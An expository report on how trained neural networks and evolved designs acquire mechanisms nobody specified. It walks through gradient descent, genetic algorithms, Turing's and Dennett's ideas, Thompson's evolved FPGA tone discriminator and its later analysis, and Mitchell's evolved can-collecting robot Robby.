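# Trained networks and evolved programs: competences whose mechanisms nobody specified

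## Programming a system and training one

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people make a system good at a task by giving it examples or tests and a score, instead of writing instructions for the task. Two of its methods, training neural networks by gradient descent and evolving designs with genetic algorithms, have produced systems that translate between languages, play board games and distinguish between tones. The makers of these systems chose a score and a rule for changing the network or design, but did not specify how it would do the task. To learn how the finished system worked, they had to analyze it, and they have not always succeeded.

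In this report, a *competence* is a reliable ability to perform a task, whatever produces it. A *mechanism* is the parts inside a system and the steps by which they produce its behaviour. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild may both reliably add two-digit numbers without sharing any mechanism.

In ordinary programming, a person writes the mechanism. A program that picks out leap years needs three rules: a year divisible by 4 is a leap year, unless it is also divisible by 100, but a year divisible by 400 is always a leap year. The programmer can state every step. If the program wrongly lists 1900 as a leap year, the programmer can find the mistake in the line that handles centuries.

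The alternative is to start with an adjustable system, run it on years that people have already sorted, score its answers, and keep the adjustments that improve the score. Here, *shaping* means changing a system by scoring its behaviour, without writing its mechanism. Suppose the sorted years run from 1901 to 2099. Every year in that range that is divisible by 4 is a leap year, including 2000, so a system that picks out every fourth year gets the same perfect score as one that applies the full rule. The two systems will give different answers for 2100, but someone who had seen only the scores could not tell which of them the shaping had produced.

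### Gradient descent

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for words. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as a cut-off, to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer of units. The last layer produces the output. The weights start at arbitrary values, which make the output useless, and training then adjusts them.

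The usual way to train a network is gradient descent. As Rothschild describes it in *The New Associationism* (2026), the method needs a *loss function*, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. It then adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss.

One weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the whole network be a single multiplication, output = *wx*, and let the training data be a single example: for the input *x* = 2 the correct output is 6. The weight *w* starts at 1. The output is therefore 2, which is 4 too low, and if the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes. For this formula it equals 2 × (output − target) × *x*, which comes to 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies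 the gradient by a small step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight:

new *w* = 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6

The output is now 5.2 and the loss has dropped from 16 to 0.64. A second step takes *w* to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03, and later steps bring *w* as close to 3 as desired, although nobody entered a 3. The step size matters, because at 0.3 the first step would have raised *w* to 5.8 and nearly doubled the loss.

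A real network has millions or billions of weights in many layers, and most of them affect the output only through other weights. The backpropagation algorithm calculates the gradient for all of them. It runs the network forwards on an example and stores each unit's output. Then it works back from the loss, layer by layer, calculating how much the loss would change if each unit's output changed slightly. It calculates each weight's gradient from the sensitivity of the loss at the unit that the weight feeds and the number that came in along that connection.

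With a second weight *v* after the first, the output is *v* × *w* × *x*. If *v* starts at 2 and *w* at 1, an input of 2 gives an output of 4 against a target of 6, and the sensitivity of the loss to the output is 2 × (4 − 6) = −4. The gradient for *v* is this sensitivity times the value *v* received, or −4 × 2 = −8. For *w*, the sensitivity is first multiplied by *v*, which gives −8, and then by the input, which gives a gradient of −16. Training then adjusts both weights in the same step.

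Unlike the one-weight network, this two-weight network has many solutions. Any pair of weights whose product is 3 brings the loss to zero, such as 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or 1.5 and 2. The pair that training reaches depends on the starting weights and the size of the steps. The loss specifies what the output must be but not how the network should produce it, which leaves a great many possibilities in a network with a billion weights.

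The correct outputs need not come from human markers. For a language model, they come from the raw text, and nobody has to annotate the grammar. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Rothschild considers it one of the field's more startling discoveries that such a simple prediction task, at sufficient scale, produces systems that translate, summarise and hold conversations. In chess, the raw signal is a win or a loss at the end of a long game, so researchers construct a target for every position. They have the network predict how promising the position will prove, then correct that prediction against the network's own later estimates. However, a low loss does not guarantee that a network has learned the mechanism a person would have hoped for. Rothschild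 remarks in passing that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of bodies that obey them, even with plenty of data.

### Genetic algorithms

Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, so a small change in a weight has to make a small, calculable change in the loss. Many things an engineer might want to improve can't be adjusted gradually in this way. For example, a wire either connects two components or does not. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) defines genetic algorithms as programs that mimic biological evolution in order to solve problems or model evolving systems. They need only a way to write each candidate design as a string of symbols, called the *genotype*, and a way to compute its *fitness*, the score that evolution raises.

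The loop has four parts, and a toy population of six-bit strings is enough to run it once. Each string's fitness is the number of 1s it contains.

- **Scoring.** The population is 111010, 001101, 010100 and 000010, with fitnesses of 4, 3, 2 and 1, an average of 2.5.
- **Selection.** The program keeps 111010 and 001101 as parents and discards the rest.
- **Recombination.** It cuts both parents after the third bit and swaps the tails, which gives the children 111101 and 001010.
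- **Mutation.** It flips an occasional bit at random. Here the change falls on the first bit of 001010, which becomes 101010.

The new population consists of the two parents and the two children. Their fitnesses are 4, 3, 5 and 3, so the average has risen to 3.75, and the best string is fitter than any in the previous generation. One more chance flip, in the fifth place of 111101, would produce the target string, 111111. Many flips will lower fitness instead, and selection removes the resulting strings.

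Anyone can see the answer to this toy problem beforehand, but in serious use the bits stand for something whose merits can only be found by testing. Mitchell's worked example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose between cooperating and taking advantage of the other. The genetic algorithm searches for good strategies. In *Genetic Algorithms*, a 1992 *Scientific American* article, John Holland wrote that the approach is attractive because it avoids one of the greatest hurdles in software design, the need to specify a problem fully in advance. According to the article's subtitle, the approach can solve "complex problems even their creators do not fully understand", and often the creators do not fully understand the solutions either.

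The two methods differ in how much information each test provides. A genetic algorithm gets one score per candidate and makes its next changes at random. Backpropagation uses every example to calculate which way to adjust each weight, which is a large part of why it can train systems too large for random variation to handle easily.

### What designers write and what they leave out

People who train or evolve systems still make a great many decisions, and none of these is trivial.

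| | Written program | Trained network | Evolved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | A programming language | The architecture: layers, units, connections | The encoding: what each symbol in the genotype stands for |
| Test | Whatever cases the author tries | The training data | The conditions under which candidates run |
| Score | The author's judgement | The loss | The fitness |
| Rule of change | The author edits the text | Gradient descent, with a step size | Selection, recombination, mutation |
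| Mechanism | The author writes it | Nobody writes it | Nobody writes it |

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the same division of labour for the networks the company trains: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." People mean this when they call such systems grown rather than built, or compare their designers to breeders.

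Somebody put each line of a written program there for a reason, and a colleague who finds a line puzzling can ask what the reason was. In a trained network, nobody had a reason for giving a particular weight its value. This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because large written programs also often surprise the people who wrote them.

### Turing's ignorant teacher

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) anticipated this in the paper that proposed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing guessed that a machine would need about a thousand million binary digits of storage to play the game well. At Turing's own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write a program of that size by hand, provided that none of their work was discarded. Turing concluded that "some more expeditious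 method seems desirable".

Turing proposed writing a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it instead of waiting for a random one. Gradient descent does something similar automatically for each weight, without a person tracing the cause.

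Turing also argued that if a teacher can communicate with a pupil only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". Turing therefore wanted other channels too, including a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders.

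Near the end of the paper, Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able to predict some of what the machine does. He expected this ignorance to be greatest during the later education of a machine with a well-tried design. In ordinary computation, by contrast, the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, which Turing said people achieve only with a struggle.

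The qualification about prediction has held up less well. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, says that how and why general-purpose models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". A teacher who knows the mechanism can work out what a pupil will do in a new situation, but one who knows only the pupil's past behaviour has to extrapolate, like someone who has only watched the every-fourth-year system pass its tests up to 2099.

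Turing's paper also explains why the teacher may know so little about how a trained machine works. It describes learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and the number of satisfactory solutions is probably very large. The search stops at one of them, which need not be the one a person would have written.

### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities that do not rest on understanding. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) begins with Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin who complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory one could make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the idea MacKenzie found absurd is exactly right, and he compares it to a second inversion, which he credits to Turing, that a perfect computing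 machine need not know what arithmetic is. Before Turing, "computer" was a job, and many who held it had degrees in mathematics, but Turing showed that the work did not require understanding. Similarly, a cuckoo chick benefits from pushing its host's eggs out of the nest without needing to understand why.

The two inversions differ in where comprehension is missing, which matters for trained systems. A pocket calculator does not understand arithmetic, but its designers did, so anyone puzzled by it can consult them. The cuckoo has no designers to consult. Dennett illustrates the difference with the food sieve that a caddis-fly larva builds in a stream, which closely resembles a lobster trap. There are good reasons for the features of both. People have understood, discussed and even patented the reasons for the lobster trap, but the reasons for the sieve were never represented anywhere, in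 the larva or in natural selection. A trained network is more like the sieve. There may be a good reason why its weights do what they do, and the first person to state it may be a researcher who works it out years later.

Such a system may still understand something. Dennett holds that comprehension comes in degrees, and that as a competence grows, insisting that it involves no comprehension at all sounds "less and less persuasive". The people who trained a language model can be ignorant of how it does arithmetic whether or not the model understands arithmetic.

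The maker's share of the work also varies by degree. *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (Dennett, 2001) describes a thought experiment in which Dr Frankenstein builds a creature called Spakesheare, which writes a play called *Spamlet*. If the text was already stored in the creature's memory, Frankenstein is the author and the creature is a fancy word processor. If Frankenstein supplied only a stock of pseudo-memories and an urge to write, and the creature arrived at the play by generating, testing and discarding candidates, most of the design work took place inside the creature. Dennett argues that one has to look inside the creature to see where the work was done, because the play alone doesn't show it.

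Looking inside is harder than it sounds, for a reason Dennett had given twelve years earlier in an essay on connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. In *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, Dennett (1989) contrasts two ways of getting many small parts to do a large job, and credits the observation to Douglas Hofstadter. In top-down design, someone decides which posts are needed and then fills them, as in a university that runs from provost to dean to department chair to teaching assistant. Every part has a job, but the designer must anticipate the tasks that the system will meet. Opportunistic design, which Dennett takes to be nature's way, starts with many elements that are not *for* anything and uses them in whatever small roles turn out to be useful, often giving one element several roles at different times.

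Dennett argues that the parts of a neural network with a readable role may not be the ones it depends on. Statistical analysis may find a unit, which one might label the DOG unit, that is active whenever the subject is dogs and hardly ever when it is cats. Other units switch on and off in no discernible pattern. If one disables the DOG unit, the network still recognises dogs almost as well as before, but if one spares the labelled units and disables the seemingly noisy ones, it fails. The noisy units were therefore contributing to the network's performance, and the labels are poor grounds for supposing that it manipulates symbols much as a written program does. Dennett names no particular network here and gives no figures, so the passage is an informed report rather than experimental evidence. The practical warning is still sound that a readable part may not be the mechanism, and the way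 to check is to remove parts and see what breaks.

The amount of this clutter depends partly on the kind of network the designers choose to train. OpenAI trained small language models with the great majority of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit had only a few dozen connections instead of the thousands in an ordinary network. The researchers then cut each model down to the smallest set of parts that could still do a simple task. One task was to close a quoted string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit used two units in an early layer to detect a quotation mark and classify it as single or double, and an operation in a later layer to copy that type forward to the end of the string. This circuit could do the task on its own, and the full model failed at it when the researchers deleted the circuit's few connections. Nobody wrote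 those steps, though a programmer might well have. At a given model size, more zeros made the circuits easier to understand but the model less capable, and large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

Anyone who wants to understand a system that people have shaped, and not written, can put five questions to it.

1. **What did the designers specify?** The material, the tests and the rule of change are on record, and they limit what could have arisen.
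2. **What did they score?** This may differ from what they wanted, as a perfect score on the years up to 2099 differs from knowing the calendar.
3. **What mechanism arose?** The answer has to name parts and steps; restating the competence does not count.
4. **How did anyone find it?** Observing the system, taking it apart and intervening on it, which together make up *reverse engineering*, give evidence of different strength.
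5. **What is still unknown?** An explanation may cover one task out of thousands, or most of a system's behaviour but not its failures.

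## An electronic circuit evolved to tell two tones apart

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to produce an electronic circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, described the circuit and a first attempt to analyze it, which did not explain how it worked. Three years later he and his colleague Paul Layzell published a much fuller analysis that explained most of the mechanism and narrowed what remained unexplained to one physical effect.

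### The chip and the task

Thompson tested every candidate circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation, so any physical behaviour of the chip could affect the score. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuitry a computer can rearrange by writing to the chip's memory. This model, the Xilinx XC6216, had 4,096 cells in a 64 by 64 grid. Each cell could compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours, such as outputting 1 only when two inputs were both 1. It could also pass a neighbour's signal through unchanged.

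Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid and fixed in advance where the signal would enter and leave. Each genotype was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, that set the cells' functions and connections. No string could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any string.

The input was a square wave, a voltage that switches between high and low. Ideally the output would be a steady 5 volts for one frequency and a steady 0 volts for the other. Telling the frequencies apart is easy with a clock, because a circuit can count the ticks between one rise of the wave and the next. Thompson provided no clock and no timing components outside the chip.

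The cells react in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), whereas a 1 kHz wave stays high for 500,000 nanoseconds at a time and a 10 kHz wave for 50,000. If a cell took one second to react and the waves were slowed in proportion, the circuit would have to distinguish a signal that stayed high for more than a day from one that stayed high for less than three hours. Many people told Thompson that a hundred such cells could not tell the two tones apart.

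He also dropped the restrictions that digital designers place on when a logic gate's output may feed back into its own input, and allowed feedback anywhere and at any moment. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that its output usually ends up fully high or fully low. The restrictions give every gate time to settle, so designers can treat these two states as 1 and 0. Without the restrictions, the cells could produce voltages between high and low, and the circuit could depend on them.

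### The score and the search

To score a candidate, the apparatus played it ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in random order. An integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, recorded the total output during each burst. The fitness was

fitness = 1/10 × | *k*₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are two nearly equal constants. In effect, this is the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. A circuit that always puts out 5 volts scores zero. So does one that copies its input to its output, because a square wave is high half the time at any frequency and averages 2.5 volts. A circuit that averages 2.6 volts on one tone and 2.5 on the other scores a little more than zero, and selection can build on that.

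The constants differ slightly because the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two square waves. When Thompson set both constants to 1, circuits that merely copied the input received a small undeserved score, and the search got stuck on them. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could use the high output for either tone.

In earlier experiments, which failed, Thompson had scored only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a logical 0. A mutation that shifts the output slightly without crossing this threshold does not change such a score, so selection does not favor it. Thompson concluded that finding a suitable score can itself be hard.

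The algorithm was otherwise fairly standard. It began with 50 random strings. In each generation it copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49, giving the top-ranked string about twice as many expected offspring as the middle-ranked one. Two parents recombined with a probability of 0.7, and each new string had 2.7 mutations on average. Testing a candidate took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project. The run tested about 250,000 circuits, while the number of possible strings has 542 digits.

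### Five thousand generations

None of the 50 random circuits could do the task. The best one put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise. Thompson kept the output connected to an oscilloscope, which draws voltage as a line on a screen, and recorded how the best circuit changed.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input, with a very fast ripple on the high parts |
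| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz; still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz only |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches on the 10 kHz output |
| 3,500 | Correct for both tones, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no spikes |

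The ripple at generation 220 was faster than the chip's gates can switch between 0 and 1, and it held the output slightly below the normal high voltage. A threshold score would have counted this output as simply high. Later progress was also uneven. The neat response to 1 kHz at generation 1,100 had disappeared by generation 1,400. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800, the two output levels had swapped.

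The algorithm continued to generation 5,000 with no visible change, and Thompson chose the best circuit from that generation as the final one. The circuit's output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts when the tone changed, with no delay he could see.

### Taking the circuit apart

The final circuit was a tangle of feedback paths with no obvious division into parts. This did not surprise Thompson, since nothing in the encoding favoured such a division. He first traced every path that could lead to the output and discarded the cells and wires that were not on any of them, which left about half.

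He then looked for the largest set of cells that he could "clamp", or hold at a constant 0 or 1, without affecting the circuit's behaviour. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it and ran a test longer than those used during evolution. If the score fell, it released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell clamped and tried another. Some cells in the top left corner had effects too small for even these tests to detect, but clamping all of them together noticeably worsened the circuit's performance. Thompson checked these cells by watching the oscilloscope for stray spikes for several minutes at a time. The working circuit had 32 cells.

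Some of the cells that Thompson could not clamp without affecting the circuit's behaviour had no connecting path to the output. Clamping one of these cells in the top left corner had a small effect, either unwanted pulses in the output or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping the one at the bottom right badly damaged performance, even though clamping left the two active connections through that cell in place and the result of its own logical function was not sent anywhere. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the chip's power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

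This is the check that Dennett's DOG unit needed, and nobody could have predicted the result from a wiring diagram. The diagram shows every intended connection, but the mechanism also depended on physical properties that the chip's makers had not meant anyone to use.

### Moving it and warming it

A circuit that relies on the accidental physical properties of one piece of silicon may not work on another. Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously fittest circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. A hundred more generations restored perfect performance. When he and Layzell later loaded the final circuit onto a second chip of the same model, its performance also got worse.

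Temperature also shifted the boundary between the frequencies the circuit treated as high and low. At about 31°C, the usual temperature of the chip's case during evolution, the output was steady at 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz, so both test tones were well inside these ranges. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. When the chip was hot, the output occasionally dropped to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone, and when it was cold, the output occasionally jumped to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone.

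The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees to which the population had been exposed during evolution. Thompson thought no one could reasonably expect more, because its only time reference was the natural speed of its components. The score had never depended on whether a circuit worked on other chips or at other temperatures.

### What happens during a pulse

The chip made further analysis difficult. Layzell (1998) pointed out in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* that test equipment can reach only a small part of such a chip, and he built his own board for this kind of research. Observing a circuit while it works correctly also shows little more than that it works. To find the mechanism, Thompson and Layzell had to probe inside the circuit, put it in abnormal conditions, simulate it, rebuild it and look at its ancestors.

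They began by drawing the circuit as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate, though they knew this might be wrong. The drawing had three parts, labelled A, B and C. Parts A and B contained feedback loops that could oscillate. But some gates ignore one input when another has a certain value. An AND gate, for instance, gives 0 whenever either input is 0. While the tone's signal was high, a chain of such gates broke every loop in A and B, and within 20 nanoseconds all the gates in both parts settled at fixed values, where they stayed until the signal went low. Part C, which supplied the output, was a loop that could hold its value in the meantime.

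They also noticed that the output changed only when the input went from high to low. Next they tried single pulses, which the evolutionary tests had never included. After a short pulse the output went high, and after a long one it went low, in both cases within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. So the circuit was measuring how long the input stayed high, not how long it stayed low.

These two findings are hard to reconcile. If time is slowed so that a cell takes one second to react, the gates stop changing about four seconds after the pulse begins and stay still for the rest of it, which may be hours or more than a day. Within 40 seconds of the pulse's end, the output is correct for its length, so something had recorded that length while no gate was changing.

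Thompson and Layzell therefore checked whether the circuit was inactive during a pulse. Its power consumption fell to the resting level. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes disturbed or stopped the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was working, and none showed any activity during the pulse. In case they had missed very brief glitches circulating in the loops, they designed a glitch detector using two spare cells, and it detected none.

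A digital simulation confirmed how quickly the circuit settled, but the simulated circuit never distinguished between the pulses, however the researchers varied the delays and stray capacitances (unintended stores of charge). They then rebuilt the circuit from separate chips, copying how the FPGA implemented its gates and the relative delays between them, but this version didn't work either. The timing seemed to depend on some property of the original chip that neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit included.

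Thompson and Layzell found the best clue by going back through the run to the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

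They found similar oscillations inside part A of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, part A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds differ with the pulse's length. Parts B and C convert this difference into a steady high or low output, and they could reproduce this conversion in simulation. It depends on the exact delays of the signals from A to B and C. Every grey cell lay on or right next to the path of those signals, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the grey cells. The apparently disconnected cells were therefore fine-tuning the delays.

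Thompson and Layzell still did not know how the length of the pulse affects the state in which part A starts. They had ruled out continuing circuit activity, gates caught between 0 and 1, and the chip heating itself. They guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

### An assurance without a full explanation

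People were already debating whether to rely on such a circuit. In the *New Scientist* article *Creatures from primordial silicon*, Davidson (1997) quoted Inman Harvey of Sussex asking who would guarantee a safety-critical component that nobody understood, and who could be sued if it failed. Pierre Marchal, a Swiss researcher in computer architecture, was less worried, because nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either. Both men thought the answer was exhaustive testing, and that how a chip worked would not matter if it behaved properly under all likely inputs and conditions.

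Even a simple circuit with feedback can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behavior because of its own dynamics. Such failures are difficult to catch by testing. Each test during evolution lasted five seconds, so a circuit that failed once a week could easily have had a perfect score.

The partial analysis is a better guide to the circuit's long-term behaviour than more testing would be. Whenever the tone goes high, the gates return to the same fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. At 1 kHz this happens a thousand times a second, so an odd pattern of activity has no chance to build up over hours or days. Thompson and Layzell therefore judged long-term misbehaviour highly unlikely. They did not know how the circuit measured a pulse, but their argument depends only on what happens to the gates while the input is high.

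The argument is not a proof, because their own results show that some physical effect carries information about the pulse after the gates settle. Until someone identifies that effect, nobody can be certain that there is no similar, slower one. The reset also does not protect the circuit from a change of temperature or a move to another chip.

### What the retellings get wrong

Popular accounts have mostly repeated the mystery from 1996 without the answers from 1999. Davidson quoted Thompson as saying "I don't have the faintest idea how it works", which was fair at the time. Ten years later, Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) still said that nobody knew how the circuit worked. It also described the whole chip as ten cells by ten, but Thompson had used one corner of a much larger chip.

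Thompson's paper gives 32 cells for the circuit, with no separate number for the disconnected grey cells, and describes the effect of clamping some of them as small. Retellings also often say that five disconnected cells were each essential. Davidson reported 32 essential cells and "a further five" without which the circuit stopped working. Damn Interesting turned this into 37 cells in use and said that losing any one of the five would ruin the circuit.

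Damn Interesting suggested magnetic flux as the cause, and Hackaday's *On Not Designing Circuits with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2012) added "quantum weirdness" and features that are impossible for a human to program. Thompson's early suggestions included electromagnetic coupling, but the later analysis traced the grey cells' influence to signal delays, and neither he nor Layzell proposed a quantum explanation. A person could type in the winning 1,800 bits, but Thompson considered it impractical to design them on paper because that would mean solving equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon involved.

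The circuit that behaved like a radio came from a different experiment. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes how Jon Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator and got a circuit that picked up the signal from a nearby computer.

### Later evolved hardware

Other groups soon found the same dependence on physical details. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a Bell Labs study, produced FPGA circuits that oscillated at a multiple of the chosen frequency, which the scoring method registered as the target. Their frequencies also varied with the temperature and the particular piece of silicon.

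As a remedy, Thompson proposed including such variation in the test by scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. NASA researchers explored a different approach for spacecraft. *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers* describes hardware that evolves a new circuit when it detects that the old one is deteriorating.

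Research on unclocked FPGA circuits like Thompson's nearly stopped when Xilinx discontinued the chip. Its successors had secret or encrypted configuration formats, so researchers no longer knew what each bit did. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived the research on a cheap modern chip whose format other engineers had worked out. They evolved an oscillator and loaded it onto three more chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output stopped, but it returned to normal once the chip cooled. They were also trying to evolve Thompson's tone discriminator again, which was taking far longer than the oscillator.

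## Evolved programs that can be read line by line

Thompson's circuit was hard to understand partly because nobody could observe everything that happened in the silicon. A simulated program has no such hidden physics, and anyone can read its whole text, change one symbol and run it again. Some evolved programs are easy to understand, but one that picks up soda cans shows that having the full text may not be enough, so unrecorded physical effects may not be the only reason evolved designs are obscure.

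### Robby's table

In lectures for the teaching website Complexity Explorer, Melanie Mitchell introduces Robby, a simulated robot that collects empty soda cans. Robby moves around a grid of 10 by 10 squares surrounded by a wall, and about half the squares contain a can. The robot has no memory and senses only five squares: its own and the neighbouring ones to the north, south, east and west. At each step it can move in one of the four directions, move in a random direction, stay put or try to pick up a can. Picking up a can earns 10 points, trying to pick one up from an empty square loses 1, and hitting a wall loses 5. A session lasts exactly 200 actions, according to passages from Mitchell's book reproduced in Dawson College's *Project Two*.

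Each of the five squares can be empty, hold a can or be a wall, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 situations. A strategy is a table with one action for each situation. Since the order of the situations is fixed, the table can be written as a string of 243 digits from 0 to 6. This string is both the genotype and the entire program. To act, Robby finds the number of its current situation and carries out the action at that position in the string. There are 7²⁴³ possible strings, a number with 206 digits.

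Mitchell's genetic algorithm, as she describes it on Complexity Explorer, started with 200 random strings. A string's fitness was its average score over many random layouts of cans. Fletcher (2010), in *Exploring Complexity In Science and Technology*, a set of course slides on Robby, gives an example mutation rate of 0.005 per digit, or a little over one mutation per child. The children replaced the whole previous generation, and Mitchell ran the algorithm for 1,000 generations.

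For comparison, she wrote a strategy herself: if there is a can here, pick it up; otherwise, if there is a can next door, move to it; otherwise, move at random. It averaged 346 points out of a possible 500 or so, while the best evolved strategy averaged 486.

The early generations did much worse. In the run that Mitchell shows on Complexity Explorer, the best of the first 200 strings averaged −81, and in her demonstration it walked into a wall repeatedly. By generation 10, the best strategy scored 0 by standing still. The best score rose to 240 by generation 200 and 492 by generation 1,000.

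### A can left as a marker

When Mitchell compared the two strategies in the same layouts, she found that with the evolved one, Robby sometimes didn't pick up a can he was standing on. This apparent mistake makes up for the robot's lack of memory.

Suppose three cans lie in a row from west to east, with no other cans or walls nearby, and Robby is on the middle one. Under Mitchell's strategy, Robby picks up the middle can, moves to one of the outer cans and picks that up. The third can is now two squares away, out of sight, so Robby moves at random.

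Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen, in *Understanding non-modular functionality*, print the 243 digits of a highly evolved Robby. Decoding them requires the order of the squares and the order of the actions, both given in Model AI Assignments, a collection of university exercises. In the same row of cans, this Robby does the following:

| Step | West, here, east | Place in the table | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
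| 1 | can, can, can | 14th | Move west |
| 2 | empty, can, can | 11th | Pick up |
| 3 | empty, empty, can | 10th | Move east |
| 4 | empty, can, can | 11th | Pick up |
| 5 | empty, empty, can | 10th | Move east |
| 6 | empty, can, empty | 2nd | Pick up |

Robby collects all three cans in six actions. The can it leaves in the middle is what brings it back from the west.

No single entry is an instruction to use a can as a marker. The 14th makes Robby walk away from a can worth 10 points, which helps only because of what the other entries make him do next. If the 11th entry were "move east", Robby would step west off the middle can, step back east onto it, and repeat until the session ended. If the 10th were "move west", he would pick up the western can and then move back and forth between two empty squares. If the 14th were "pick up", he would take the middle can, then the eastern one, and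 then continue east, leaving the western can behind.

The habit isn't general either. When the row of cans runs from north to south instead, the relevant entry is the 110th, which is "pick up". Robby takes the middle can, then the southern one, and then moves east, leaving the northern can behind. A programmer who had thought of using markers would presumably have used them in both directions. The genetic algorithm tests each entry only through its effect on the average score, so it doesn't select for consistency between the two cases.

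The strategy of generation 200 already walked past cans, which mostly wasted time at that stage. Mitchell suggests that later generations kept the habit but confined it to situations where it helped. Biologists call such a change of function exaptation.

### Why a visible program can resist explanation

Robby is also the main example in *Evolution and modularity*, a philosophical paper in which Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013) argue that evolved designs are hard to understand for reasons beyond their unfamiliarity. They take understanding to be the ability to draw correct inferences, especially about what would happen if something were different. Someone who understands a bicycle, for example, can say what will happen if the chain comes off.

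People usually get such answers by dividing a system's task into subtasks and finding the part that performs each one. This works if the system is modular, meaning that its parts have separate roles and people can understand or change them one at a time. If changing one part alters what many others do, anyone whose model of the system leaves out those effects will get wrong answers.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen repeated Mitchell's experiment and examined a successful Robby from generation 1,500. Besides using markers, it had a habit they call vacuum cleaning. When much of the grid was empty, it followed the walls, turned inwards when it detected a can, cleared the area and went straight back to the south wall. They give three reasons why naming these habits does not explain Robby's high score.

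No habit has its own set of entries in the table, since all 243 are available for any purpose. One therefore cannot remove the use of markers while leaving the navigation alone. The habits also affect each other, because whether leaving a can helps depends on where the rest of the table will take the robot next. They depend on the surroundings too, and adding just a few walls at random made the average score collapse.

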